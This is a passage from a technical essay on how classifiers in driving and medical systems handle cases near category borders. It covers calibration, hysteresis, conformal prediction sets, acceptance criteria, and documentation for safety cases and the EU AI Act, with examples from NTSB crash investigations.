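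The rule depends on the probabilities being right at the threshold, and near a border they are often overconfident. Suppose A is "harmless object" and B is "pedestrian", and the overconfident classifier outputs $1/(1+e^{-8x})$ when the true probability of B is $1/(1+e^{-4x})$. When this classifier outputs 0.2%, the true probability is 4.3%, so ignoring the object has an expected cost of 4.3, more than twenty times the cost of slowing. With the driving costs, a car using the calibrated classifier would ignore 19 pedestrians in 100,000, and a car using the overconfident one would ignore about 275, although the two classifiers have the same accuracy.

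*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the exact probabilities Chow's rule needs are impossible to obtain in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs badly when the estimates are significantly wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each category. Exact probabilities aren't always necessary, because a classifier only needs to be right about which side of the threshold an input is on. With $c = 0.2$, for example, it doesn't matter whether the probability is 88% or 96%. But a threshold of 0.2% is hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that pedestrians make up less than 0.2% of the objects a car ignores, a tester needs 1,497 independent examples with no pedestrians among them.

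### Margins and hysteresis

A safety margin moves a threshold away from the dangerous side to allow for error. The driver monitor that NTSB tested, if given a margin for its largest gaze error, would count a gaze as on the road only when it landed at least 2.6 inches above the lower edge of the windshield. Drivers who look at the road just above that edge would get needless alerts, and the monitor would still count a gaze at a phone held higher up as on the road.

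For the bell curves, a margin that moves the threshold from 0 to −0.5 cuts the share of pedestrians that the classifier misses from 2.3% to 0.6%, but raises the share of harmless objects that it labels "pedestrian" from 2.3% to 6.7%. A margin calculated for clear weather may be too small in fog, when the measurements are less accurate.

Hysteresis is a rule that requires stronger evidence to change a label than to keep it. Suppose a tracked person is labelled "pedestrian" and the software changes the label to "cyclist" only when the cyclist score is at least 0.2 higher than the pedestrian score. Scores of 0.44 for pedestrian and 0.50 for cyclist would not change the label.

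Suppose the gap between the two scores varies randomly around zero from frame to frame, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the camera takes ten frames a second. Without hysteresis, the label changes about five times a second. Requiring a lead of 0.2 before the label switches reduces this to about one change every four seconds.

Hysteresis delays the label change when the person really does change category. If she gets on the bicycle and the cyclist score then leads by 0.3 on average, the label changes after 1.2 frames on average. If it leads by only 0.1, the change takes 0.63 seconds, in which a car at 45 mph travels nearly 13 metres. Hysteresis also makes a wrong first label as hard to change as a right one. Designers can reduce this danger by requiring little evidence to assign the label that calls for more caution and strong evidence to remove it.

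The planner should still receive the scores along with the steadier label that hysteresis produces. Even with hysteresis, the system should keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, as Uber's redesigned software did after the Tempe crash.

### A broader category

If a person scores 0.48 for pedestrian and 0.45 for cyclist, the classifier can add the two scores and report a "vulnerable road user" with 93% probability. Small shifts between the two scores then need not affect the planner's decisions. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) suggest a similar approach for vehicles, as an untested idea for further work. The classifier would report "vehicle" when it is uncertain between "car" and "truck".

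Using a broader category makes the planner's predictions less precise. If the category covers both pedestrians and cyclists, the planner has to allow for both a walker and a fast rider, so the car must leave more room. This is reasonable because the same cautious action protects both. The approach fails when the choice is between a cardboard box and a concrete block, because their common category, "object", does not indicate whether the car needs to avoid the obstacle.

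Medical image classification has a similar problem. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) grouped seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment. When they required prediction sets that reliably included the correct category, most of the sets included both benign and malignant.

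### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method that turns a classifier's scores into a set of categories. It needs labelled calibration examples that the developers didn't use for training. In the usual recipe, which *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) sets out, each example gets a score of one minus the probability that the classifier gave to its true category. With $n$ examples and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the score in position

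$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. For a new input, the set contains every category whose probability is at least $1 - \hat q$.

With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If this is 0.58, the set contains every category with a probability of at least 0.42. The person with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.45 gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}, and someone with a probability of 0.98 for pedestrian gets {pedestrian}. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), an image of a traffic accident in fire-like light received the set {Fire, TrafficCollision}.

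The guarantee rests on a counting argument. If the new input comes from the same mix as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among them. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being in the first 90, which is when the set contains the true category:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

This 90% probability is an average over all inputs and all the calibration samples the developers might have drawn. With one particular sample of 99 examples, the true coverage can easily be 87% or 93%. Using about 1,000 examples reduces this typical variation from 3 percentage points to 1. The guarantee also doesn't mean that a set containing only "pedestrian" is right 90% of the time. The "true category" is the label that the annotators assigned, so if they disagree about a woman astride her bicycle, the guarantee applies to whichever label the developers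 kept.

Mehrtens and colleagues show that very different systems can meet the guarantee when there are two categories. One could meet a 90% target with 80% correct single answers, 10% wrong ones and 10% sets containing both categories. Another could meet it by returning both categories 90% of the time and a wrong single answer the rest of the time.

In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) combined category sets with ranges for the corners of each object's box and tested this on three road datasets. Ranges that widened when the detector was less certain overlapped the true boxes up to 19% better than fixed-width ranges, without losing coverage. The improvement was in locating objects rather than classifying them, so it provides little evidence about borders between categories.

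*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a guarantee calculated only for detected objects does not cover objects the detector missed. Some methods also calibrate the detection threshold so that the guarantee covers missed objects, but the one the paper describes does not limit false alarms.

### When the average hides the border

If a classifier is already more accurate than the coverage target, it can meet the target without ever returning two categories. The bell-curve classifier is right on 97.7% of inputs. With a 95% target and a common rule that replaces an empty set with the top category, it returns one category for every input. Between −0.5 and +0.5, that category is wrong 27% of the time.

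With a coverage target of 99%, the sets contain both categories for 3.7% of inputs, and coverage in the strip rises to 94%. But in a district where 30% of inputs fall in the strip, overall coverage drops to 97.7%, so the miss rate is 2.3%, more than twice the 1% the designers allowed.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah, 2026) reports this pattern in CT images of 11 abdominal organs. The classifier was 93.2% accurate and often confused the left kidney with the right kidney or the spleen. With a coverage target of 90%, a standard method that penalises large sets gave more than one organ for only 10 of 17,778 test images, and only six of those ten sets included the correct organ. Across all test images, 93.2% of the sets included the correct organ, which is above the target.

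They then chose the penalty that gave the most even coverage across set sizes. The new version returned more than one organ for 1,244 images (7%), and the average set contained 1.09 organs. Coverage was 95.7% overall and at least 94% for every set size that occurred.

The size of the difference between 60% and 94% is uncertain. Six out of ten is compatible with a true coverage anywhere from 26% to 88%, and the 1,244 images in the second result are mostly different from those in the first. In the follow-up checks, the chosen penalty was always zero, so the improvement may come only from no longer penalizing large sets. On a second collection, of bowel tissue, the lowest coverage for any set size was 88%, below the target. The images were also only 28 pixels wide, which creates ambiguity that a real scan might not have.

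Average coverage can also hide poor coverage of a dangerous category. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks on photographs of seven skin conditions and calibrated them on 500 images. Overall, the prediction sets included the correct diagnosis as often as the target required, but they did so more often than required for harmless moles and less often for melanoma. In a second experiment, on tissue slides, coverage fell below the target at clinics that had supplied no training images. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from those clinics brought coverage back to the target.

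### Coverage by category or slice

Developers can calibrate a separate threshold for each category, so that the guarantee applies to melanoma specifically. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) explains that this requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ examples of each category, where $\alpha$ is the allowed error rate. That is 9 examples for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the threshold would fall beyond the last ranked example, so the method has to include that category in every set. If nuScenes contains only about ten scooter riders, a 99% guarantee for them would add "scooter rider" to every set, including those for lamp posts.

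Several methods try to help categories with few examples. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) reports that when similar categories are grouped, rare ones that fit no group still get the ordinary shared threshold. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) uses descriptions of a category that has no calibration data to estimate its threshold, but guarantees only overall coverage. In *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees*, Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026) guarantee the unweighted average of coverage across categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. An average of 90% could still mean 99% coverage for pedestrians, 96% for cyclists and 75% for scooter riders.

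| Calibration | What the guarantee covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All examples together | Average over all inputs | Rare categories and border cases can fall far below it |
| Each category separately | Every category | Needs examples of each, and can give large sets |
| Macro-coverage | Plain average over categories | One category can still fall short |
| Separate slices | Every slice | The software must recognise the slice while driving |

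Calibrating by category still doesn't isolate border cases, because most pedestrians are easy to recognise. Developers would need to calibrate on a slice such as "person whose box overlaps a bicycle's". The software must be able to assign a person to the slice without knowing the true category, and this definition allows that. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) says the simplest version of the method gives exact coverage only for separate groups, so slices used with that version mustn't overlap.

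Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every individual input from limited data without further assumptions. They instead aim to improve coverage on inputs where the classifier is confidently wrong. Their method combines the classifier's confidence with a separate estimate of how far the classifier departs from the best possible rule, and it generally improved coverage for categories and subgroups of images.

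*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports that repairs to predictions of how Alzheimer's disease will progress restored the target coverage for most high-risk groups, but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that methods of this kind often improve subgroup coverage by making the prediction sets much larger.

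### Planning for the worst plausible category

A planner that receives a set of possible categories can choose the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. For the set {pedestrian, shadow}, the worst penalties are 100 for ignoring the object, 1 for braking and 0.2 for slowing, so the car slows regardless of which category has the higher score.

If the set is {shadow}, however, this rule makes the car drive on as if a pedestrian were impossible. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct this by including the chance that the truth lies outside the set. If $\ell_{\text{in}}$ is an action's worst cost inside the set and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ its worst cost outside, its worst expected cost is

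$$\ell_{\text{in}} + \alpha \max(0,\ \ell_{\text{out}} - \ell_{\text{in}}).$$

For the set {shadow} and $\alpha = 0.05$, ignoring the shape has a loss of 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5, while slowing still has a loss of 0.2. Ignoring the shape becomes the best action only when $\alpha$ is below 0.2%, the same threshold as before. A 95% guarantee is therefore much too weak to justify ignoring it. The formula also assumes that the guarantee holds for this particular input, which conformal prediction doesn't ensure.

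Wang and Dobriban tested their method on chest X-rays in four categories, with four possible actions and 20 random splits of the data. In one version, they multiplied the penalty for severe mistakes by ten, so that doing nothing for a patient with pneumonia had a penalty of 100. For a patient whose set contains only "normal", their formula recommends further tests once $\alpha$ exceeds 6%, but the simpler rule always recommends doing nothing. As $\alpha$ grew, the average penalty rose sharply under the simpler rule but stayed stable under their method, which almost eliminated the worst mistakes.

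With the original costs, their method still made fewer of the worst mistakes, but its average cost was slightly higher than that of a competing method built on the simpler rule. They also ran what they call a toy driving experiment, in which a detector processed real road images and the planner chose among invented actions. Their method's average cost was as low as or lower than that of every other method. No car carried out the chosen actions, so the experiment tests the decision rule but not its effect on traffic.

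### Avoiding a collision without a category

Some collision avoidance does not require classifying the obstacle. Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects. It stops whether the obstacle is a person, a pallet or a ladder, so confusing one with another does no harm.

Speed makes this much harder for a car. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s², a vehicle needs about 7 metres to stop from 5 metres per second and 49 metres from 20. Stopping for any object is practical at the lower speed, when only the next 7 metres matter, but at the higher speed the car would have to brake for every plastic bag and patch of spray within 49 metres. Ferreira and colleagues consider stopping a car for all sensed objects too conservative, because a vehicle moving ahead may require only slight deceleration.

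The rule still suits car parks, manoeuvres after a collision and use as a final safeguard at short range. Measured speed can also make it more selective, since the software can calculate where an object could be in two seconds without classifying it. But the detector still has to determine whether something is there, so the border between "object" and "background" remains.

### Needless braking and overloaded reviewers

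The strongest objection to all these designs is that cautious actions can also hurt people. A car that brakes for shadows can cause a rear-end collision, and ATG suppressed braking in Tempe because it feared false alarms. Ferreira and colleagues warn that emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway, and that returning control to a human is hazardous when a fast reaction is needed.

In the bell-curve example, suppose pedestrians and harmless objects are equally common. If the car can only brake for an object or ignore it, the penalties of 100 and 1 make it brake for 20% of the harmless objects. If it can also slow down, it brakes for just under 1% of them but slows down for 32%. On a road with few pedestrians, it would slow down or brake for a smaller share of harmless objects, but still often enough to annoy passengers.

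The calculation can include the harm that braking causes. If rear-end collisions raise the penalty for needless braking from 1 to 10, the car should brake only when the probability of a pedestrian is above 98%. The threshold for slowing stays at 0.2%, so the higher penalty makes the car respond more gently to a possible pedestrian but doesn't make it ignore one.

A cautious classifier can also refer more cases to human reviewers than they can handle. In *Beyond Confidence*, Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier that declined to answer when it was too uncertain. As simulated rain, fog, snow and blur grew worse, its refusal rate rose from 13.5% to 63.4%. The inputs were everyday photographs and 3D models of objects, so these percentages don't carry over to roads. But a similar rise in bad weather would overwhelm a remote operator who could review only 20% of cases.

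Designers can cap the number of refusals, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* proposes a method with two such caps. A cap limits the reviewers' workload but forces the classifier to answer difficult cases when ambiguity increases. In bad weather, it is safer to slow the whole fleet or suspend the service. Under ordinary conditions, relatively few extra reviews can be needed to avoid each error. In Octadion and colleagues' CT test, the classifier returned several possible organs for about 1,230 more images and left out the correct organ for about 450 fewer, or roughly one fewer omission for every three extra reviews.

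### When a second sensor helps

Better evidence reduces both danger and needless caution. The table below uses the losses of 100, 1 and 0.2 and adds a second sensor with the same two bell curves. The correlation measures how much the two sensors' errors coincide.

| Evidence | Harmless objects the car slows for | Harmless objects it brakes for | Pedestrians ignored per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
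| One sensor | 32% | 0.9% | 19 |
| Two sensors, correlation 0.5 | 16% | 0.5% | 13 |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 4% | 0.1% | 4 |

If the two sensors' errors have a correlation of 1, the second sensor changes nothing. A camera and a laser scanner on the same bumper may both see a cyclist head-on, so neither can see the bicycle's length. A roadside scanner would see the bicycle from the side. Radar adds the cyclist's speed, but this helps only once she is moving.

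Ferreira and colleagues conclude that other sensors work well for checking where objects are, but that simple sensor signals can't adequately check a pure classification. This is a little too strong for pedestrians and cyclists, since a measured length or speed sometimes separates them. But it holds for the woman astride her bicycle, because if her label depends on a rule about her foot, and both sensors already have a clear view of the foot, a third sensor doesn't help classify her.

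Agreement between two sensors can be misleading. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman point out in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* that checking for inconsistencies works only if enough of the decisions are correct. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong on 27% of border cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 7% of cases and they disagree on 39%, so the planner can slow down when they disagree. If the errors have the same cause, both are wrong on the same 27% and never disagree, so the planner gets no warning.

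## What to document before deployment

A planner that slows down when two classifiers disagree depends on an estimate of how often both are wrong at once. That estimate comes from particular inputs and one version of the software, and engineers who rely on it a year later may not know which inputs or which version. A border record is a document of about two pages that keeps such facts together for one pair of categories.

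### The contents of a border record

The record starts with the two categories and the exact labelling rule, because the rule determines which outputs count as errors. Next come the system's response to each category and who could get hurt if the classifier mistakes either one for the other. Documenting "vehicle" and "other" for ATG's test cars would have required writing down that the software treats a moving car as stationary once its label changes to "other", and a reader might have questioned that before the Tempe crash.

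The next part describes the test. It lists the properties the testers varied and the range of each, such as angles from 0 to 90 degrees in dry daylight with adult riders, so an engineer can see that the test did not cover children in rain. It also states where the inputs came from and how the testers determined the correct category for each. The results include the midpoint and width of the transition curve and the confusion rate in each direction, all with confidence intervals based on the number of independent riders rather than frames. If people also classified the inputs, the record gives the share who chose each category.

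The last part records decisions about which safeguard to use, how much remaining risk to accept, which signs after release would show that the risk is higher than expected, and which changes would make the results out of date. A named person should sign this part, because deciding how much risk is acceptable takes judgment as well as measurement.

### The driver-gaze test as a record

The table below is a record filled in with data from NTSB's test of Ford's driver monitor, in which a driver in a parked car looked at markers and a phone. An empty cell means the item was not measured or decided in the test.

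| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Categories | "Front Windshield" and "Instruments" |
| Labelling rule | Estimated direction of gaze |
| System | 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, parked, with hands-free monitoring emulated |
| Software version of the test car | |
| Action for "Front Windshield" | A reading of 0.2 seconds resets the distraction timer |
| Action for "Instruments" | Visual alert after 5 seconds, chime after 3 more, then stronger alerts and finally braking |
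| Harm if a gaze off the road counts as "Front Windshield" | A distracted driver gets no alert |
| Harm if a gaze at the road counts as "Instruments" | Needless alerts, and in the end needless braking |
| Properties varied | Five gaze targets; phone absent, horizontal or vertical |
| Origin of inputs | Staged, with one driver posed to match an image from the Philadelphia crash |
| Check on the right answer | The driver confirmed each fixation aloud |
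| Markers above the border | 6 of 6 correct (error rate up to 39%) |
| Markers below the border | 5 of 6 correct, 1 alternating (error rate up to 58%) |
| Top of steering wheel, no phone | 1 of 1 "Instruments" |
| Phone | 2 of 2 "Front Windshield" (error rate at least 22%) |
| Midpoint and width of the transition | |
| Human disagreement | |
| Safeguard | |
| Remaining risk | |
| Monitoring signal | |
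| Changes that require retesting | |

The limits in brackets are at 95% confidence and assume the fixations are independent, which is optimistic for a single driver. NTSB reports that both crashed cars had version 1.0 of BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, but its appendix on the test gives no version for the test car. An engineer who later repeated the test and got a different result couldn't tell from this record whether a software update was responsible.

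NTSB designed the test to investigate a crash, so Ford is responsible for filling the last four empty cells. Ford could base some entries for the safeguard on NTSB's recommendations. NTSB recommended that the monitor distinguish a glance at the road from a glance at an object between the driver and the road, and that it warn drivers whose short glances away add up over a longer period.

The example also shows a weakness of recording one border at a time. Without the phone, all five readings were correct, so a team that tested only that condition would have recorded no errors. The record therefore also needs to state what the system infers from each category, such as that "Front Windshield" means attention to the road. Testers should look for cases where the category is right but the inference is wrong.

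### From the record to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "the car leaves cyclists enough room in this district at up to 50 km/h", and divides it into smaller claims that are narrow enough to test. One of these might be that confusing a slow cyclist with a pedestrian rarely leads to an unsafe approach, and the border record is the evidence for that claim.

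Suppose the car meets 20,000 border cases per million km, and the record supports the claim that the classifier mislabels at most 5% of them. That is at most 1,000 mislabelled people per million km. The team then simulates 299 approaches to mislabelled people with the safeguard switched on, and none is unsafe. This rules out an unsafe-approach rate above 1%, so the car makes at most 10 unsafe approaches per million km. To claim fewer than one, the team would need 2,995 simulations without a failure, or a much better classifier.

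Each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence, but the confidence that both hold could be as low as 90%. The argument assumes that the simulated people resemble the ones the classifier would mislabel on the street, and that 20 cases per 1,000 km is the right rate for the district. A safety case should state such assumptions next to the numbers, because reviewers are more likely to find a mistake in the assumptions than in the arithmetic.

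Refuting a claim with evidence is far easier than supporting one. For example, the two phone readings are enough to refute a claim that Ford's monitor alerts any driver who stops watching the road for five seconds.

*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) covers how to argue that test data are adequate, a step that safety cases often skip. The paper defines a test set as adequate if it uncovers every kind of defect that the engineers consider critical to safety. The process starts with an existing test set and one measure of its quality, such as how many combinations of weather and lighting it covers. If the set falls short, the team adds inputs, checks that the component performs worse on them, and repeats the process with another measure.

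Sahu and Carlan tried a process for adding harder inputs to test sets on a stop-sign classifier and a program that finds railway track in images. Measured performance fell on the enlarged test sets. The drop shows that the new inputs were harder, as intended, so the lower score doesn't estimate performance in service. Sahu and Carlan also accept that a considerable part of the input space will remain untested. They would add a monitor to catch unfamiliar inputs while the system runs, and use the failures it misses to measure the remaining risk. For border cases, this measure would probably be too low to be useful on its own, because nobody counts a failure in service unless something else reveals it.

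### Acceptance criteria before results

The team should set the limit for passing before it runs the test, and base it on the harm that errors would cause rather than on what the classifier can probably achieve. In the example above, the 5% limit comes from the number of unsafe approaches the team will accept. Each direction of error should have its own limit, since two classifiers with the same accuracy on a slice can make very different mistakes.

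A written criterion might be "With 95% confidence, the classifier labels at most 5% of slow cyclists as pedestrians." With 300 independent cyclists, the classifier passes if it mislabels no more than 8. This cutoff is 2.7% of the sample, lower than the 5% limit, because a classifier that exceeds the limit could still make few errors in the sample by chance. A classifier with a true error rate of 2% has an 85% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 3% has a 45% chance, although both are within the limit. A team that finds this too strict can plan a larger sample, but it has to do so before the test.

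Suppose the classifier mislabels 12 of the 300 cyclists in the sample. The engineers look at the failures, decide that five of the cyclists were too ambiguous to count, and remove them, so the result becomes 7 of 295, which passes. Each exclusion may be defensible, but nobody looked for ambiguous cyclists among the 288 that the classifier got right. The plan should therefore define the exclusion criteria, and people who haven't seen the classifier's output should apply them to the whole sample.

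The plan should also cover what the team will do after a failure. They could restrict the car to places with fewer cyclists, add a safeguard, or retrain and test again on new inputs. If the team finds that the limit was wrong, for example because a new simulation shows that the mistake is less harmful than assumed, they can change it but should record the old limit, the date and the reason.

Outside bodies sometimes set criteria that a manufacturer can't adjust. According to the NTSB, the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars for safety, requires an alert after the driver looks away for 3 seconds, or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. Only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. In the 30 seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds, well over the 10-second limit. Ford's monitor alerted him twice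 in that time but classified him as attentive throughout the last five seconds.

Euro NCAP's criteria can also leave gaps. According to NTSB's summary, they include phones held at 9 to 11 o'clock or 1 to 3 o'clock on the steering wheel. A phone at 12 o'clock falls between those ranges, so a team that wants to rule out the Philadelphia failure should test that position even if the rating doesn't require it.

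### When to test again

Retraining can move a boundary without changing the accuracy, because the errors it removes on one side can roughly offset those it adds on the other. In the bell-curve example, thresholds of −0.25 and +0.25 are equally accurate, but if category B is "pedestrian", the first misses 1.2% of pedestrians and the second 4.0%. In a real dataset, border cases may be so rare that added errors barely change overall accuracy even when nothing offsets them. If border cases make up 0.3% of the test set and their error rate rises by 5 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by 0.015 points.

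The easiest check is to run the old and new versions on the same saved border inputs. Suppose the old version makes 40 errors on 400 inputs and the new one makes 60. If the team treated these as two separate samples, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. Comparing the outputs one by one might show that 30 inputs went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The list of changed inputs also shows which people the new version mislabels.

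Saved inputs stop being a useful test if developers tune the classifier until it passes them, so the team should keep some of them secret from the developers and replace them regularly. Which tests are needed after a change depends on what changed.

| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, or shrinking the network | The boundary | Saved border inputs, then transition curves if outputs differ |
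| New camera or camera position | The inputs | Fresh recordings of border cases |
| New category or labelling rule | The right answers | Labelling, then every test of the affected pairs |
| New condition in the planner | The action | Simulated drives |
| New district or season | The mix of inputs | The count of border cases and the risk estimate |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal version of this for medical devices, called the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes how it intends to change a model, how it will test the changes, and what the acceptance criteria are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A border record could supply some of the tests.

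Some changes happen on the road without the developer's knowledge, so the record needs to include a monitoring signal that reaches the developer. NTSB found that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. The module that should have stored images of the road and data on detected vehicles had recorded nothing about the crash. NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new cars with partial automation to notify their manufacturer of such crashes and record alerts and system faults.

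A classifier's output is a poor signal of its confident errors. In San Antonio, the monitor rated the driver attentive with medium to high confidence. A better check would combine the monitor's rating with independent evidence, for example by flagging a driver who is rated attentive but doesn't react to a collision warning.

### What the standards contain

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 covers hazards that road vehicles create when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera and classifier misjudge a scene. Sahu and Carlan report that the standard requires data sets that closely approximate the real world but gives no practical guidance on collecting them. Such a data set will contain few border cases, so a team also needs a separate set of them to measure the classifier's performance near the border.

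ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full ISO standard. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that operate without a human driver, requires a safety case but sets no pass mark for performance. AMLAS, a 2021 University of York guide for developers of machine-learning components, has six stages, from defining the scope of the safety argument to deployment, and provides an argument pattern for each. Developers could use a border record as evidence under any of these, but they still have to choose the borders.

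In aviation, the 2024 issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. For medical devices, FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends reporting performance for subgroups of patients, which are usually defined by age, sex or the clinic that supplied the data. A device could perform equally well in all of these subgroups and still be unreliable for patients whose disease is between two grades.

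### What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

The EU AI Act's most relevant legal duties for high-risk AI systems are in Annex IV, Article 13 and Article 15. Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and contains at least the elements in Annex IV. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lets small and medium-sized companies provide these elements on a simplified form.

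Annex IV requires information on the system's limitations, its expected overall accuracy, its accuracy for specific groups of people and its foreseeable unintended outcomes. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include the tested accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it, and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups. Article 15 requires developers to declare accuracy levels and to make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. It sets no numerical limit, but the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

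None of these provisions mentions borders between categories. A developer could declare an accuracy of 97.7%, break it down by age and sex, and omit the 27% error rate near the border. Article 13's reference to "known and foreseeable circumstances" is the best argument that this is not enough, since it seems to include a border region that the developer has measured or should have expected. The duty to report by group is less useful, because riders with one foot on the ground probably don't count as a group of people, though wheelchair users clearly do. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions.

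These duties don't yet apply, and they won't apply directly to many perception systems. The European Union's *Article 15* now has two starting dates, and the law that governs the product determines whether either applies.

| Product | Do Articles 11, 13 and 15 apply? |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in critical infrastructure | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in medical devices | Yes, from 2 August 2028, with possible exceptions |
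| Type-approved road vehicles | Not directly |
| Machinery | Not directly, since the 2026 amendment |

The exceptions for medical devices depend on the Commission, which has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. For machinery, *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that legislators wanted to avoid overlap with the machinery regulation and moved to sector-specific rules.

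Cars fall under type-approval, the system by which authorities approve a vehicle model before sale. Only the Act's classification rule and a few of its other articles apply to products in this category. Under Article 109, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts later rules under the vehicle safety regulation. The maker of a pedestrian classifier for a type-approved car therefore has no direct duty under Articles 11, 13 or 15, and future vehicle rules will determine how many of their requirements apply to that maker. Existing vehicle rules can still be demanding. For example, NTSB notes that the EU has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

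Under the amended Act, AI used only for quality control doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A classifier that looks for cracks in engine disks therefore counts as a safety component, while one that sorts scratched door panels doesn't. An inspection tool that a factory bought for cosmetic defects and now also uses on brake parts would need a new assessment.

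A new European Union provision comes close to requiring a border record. When another company takes over legal responsibility for a system, for example by modifying it substantially, the original provider must tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes". This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly ruled out any change that would make its system high-risk. A list of measured borders would be a natural way to meet the duty.

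### Too many records, or records that nobody reads

For a classifier with 28 categories, a two-page record for each of the 378 pairs would fill 756 pages, and a 29th category would add another 56. Developers don't need most of these records. If ranking the pairs by action, harm and frequency leaves 12 worth testing, their full records take 24 pages, and each of the other pairs needs one line giving the reason for leaving it out. Developers need that line because the reason can stop applying. A pair that was harmless when the planner responded to both categories in the same way needs a full record once the responses differ.

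Adding test conditions can also lengthen the record, because each new kind of weather multiplies the combinations to test. The team can keep the record short by stating which combinations it tested and limiting its claims to those. This narrows the operational design domain, which the company may not like.

The objection that people will write records but not use them is harder to answer. Before the Tempe crash, ATG knew that people crossed between junctions but didn't use this knowledge in its software, and it might have ignored another document too.

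After that crash, NTSB (2019) evidently recognized this danger. It recommended that NHTSA require safety self-assessment reports from anyone who tests automated driving on public roads, and separately that NHTSA evaluate those reports and determine whether the safeguards are appropriate. It also recommended that Arizona have a group of experts review each developer's risk management plan before granting a permit.

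A company can apply the same idea internally by holding any release with an unmet criterion or an empty required cell until a named person accepts the risk in writing. A second team can also repeat one randomly chosen test from each record, which would soon expose results that nobody can reproduce. These measures take time, and managers under pressure can still sign without reading. But a signature next to an empty cell at least shows investigators who accepted the risk and what that person could have known.

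Lawyers may object that a written list of weaknesses will help the other side in court after a crash. This gives a company a reason to keep its records vague, or not to look for weaknesses at all. Doing so is risky for systems that fall directly under the EU AI Act, because Article 13 covers foreseeable circumstances as well as known ones. Elsewhere, a regulator that wants honest records may have to require them from every company, so that the most careful company isn't the only one with a written record of its weaknesses.
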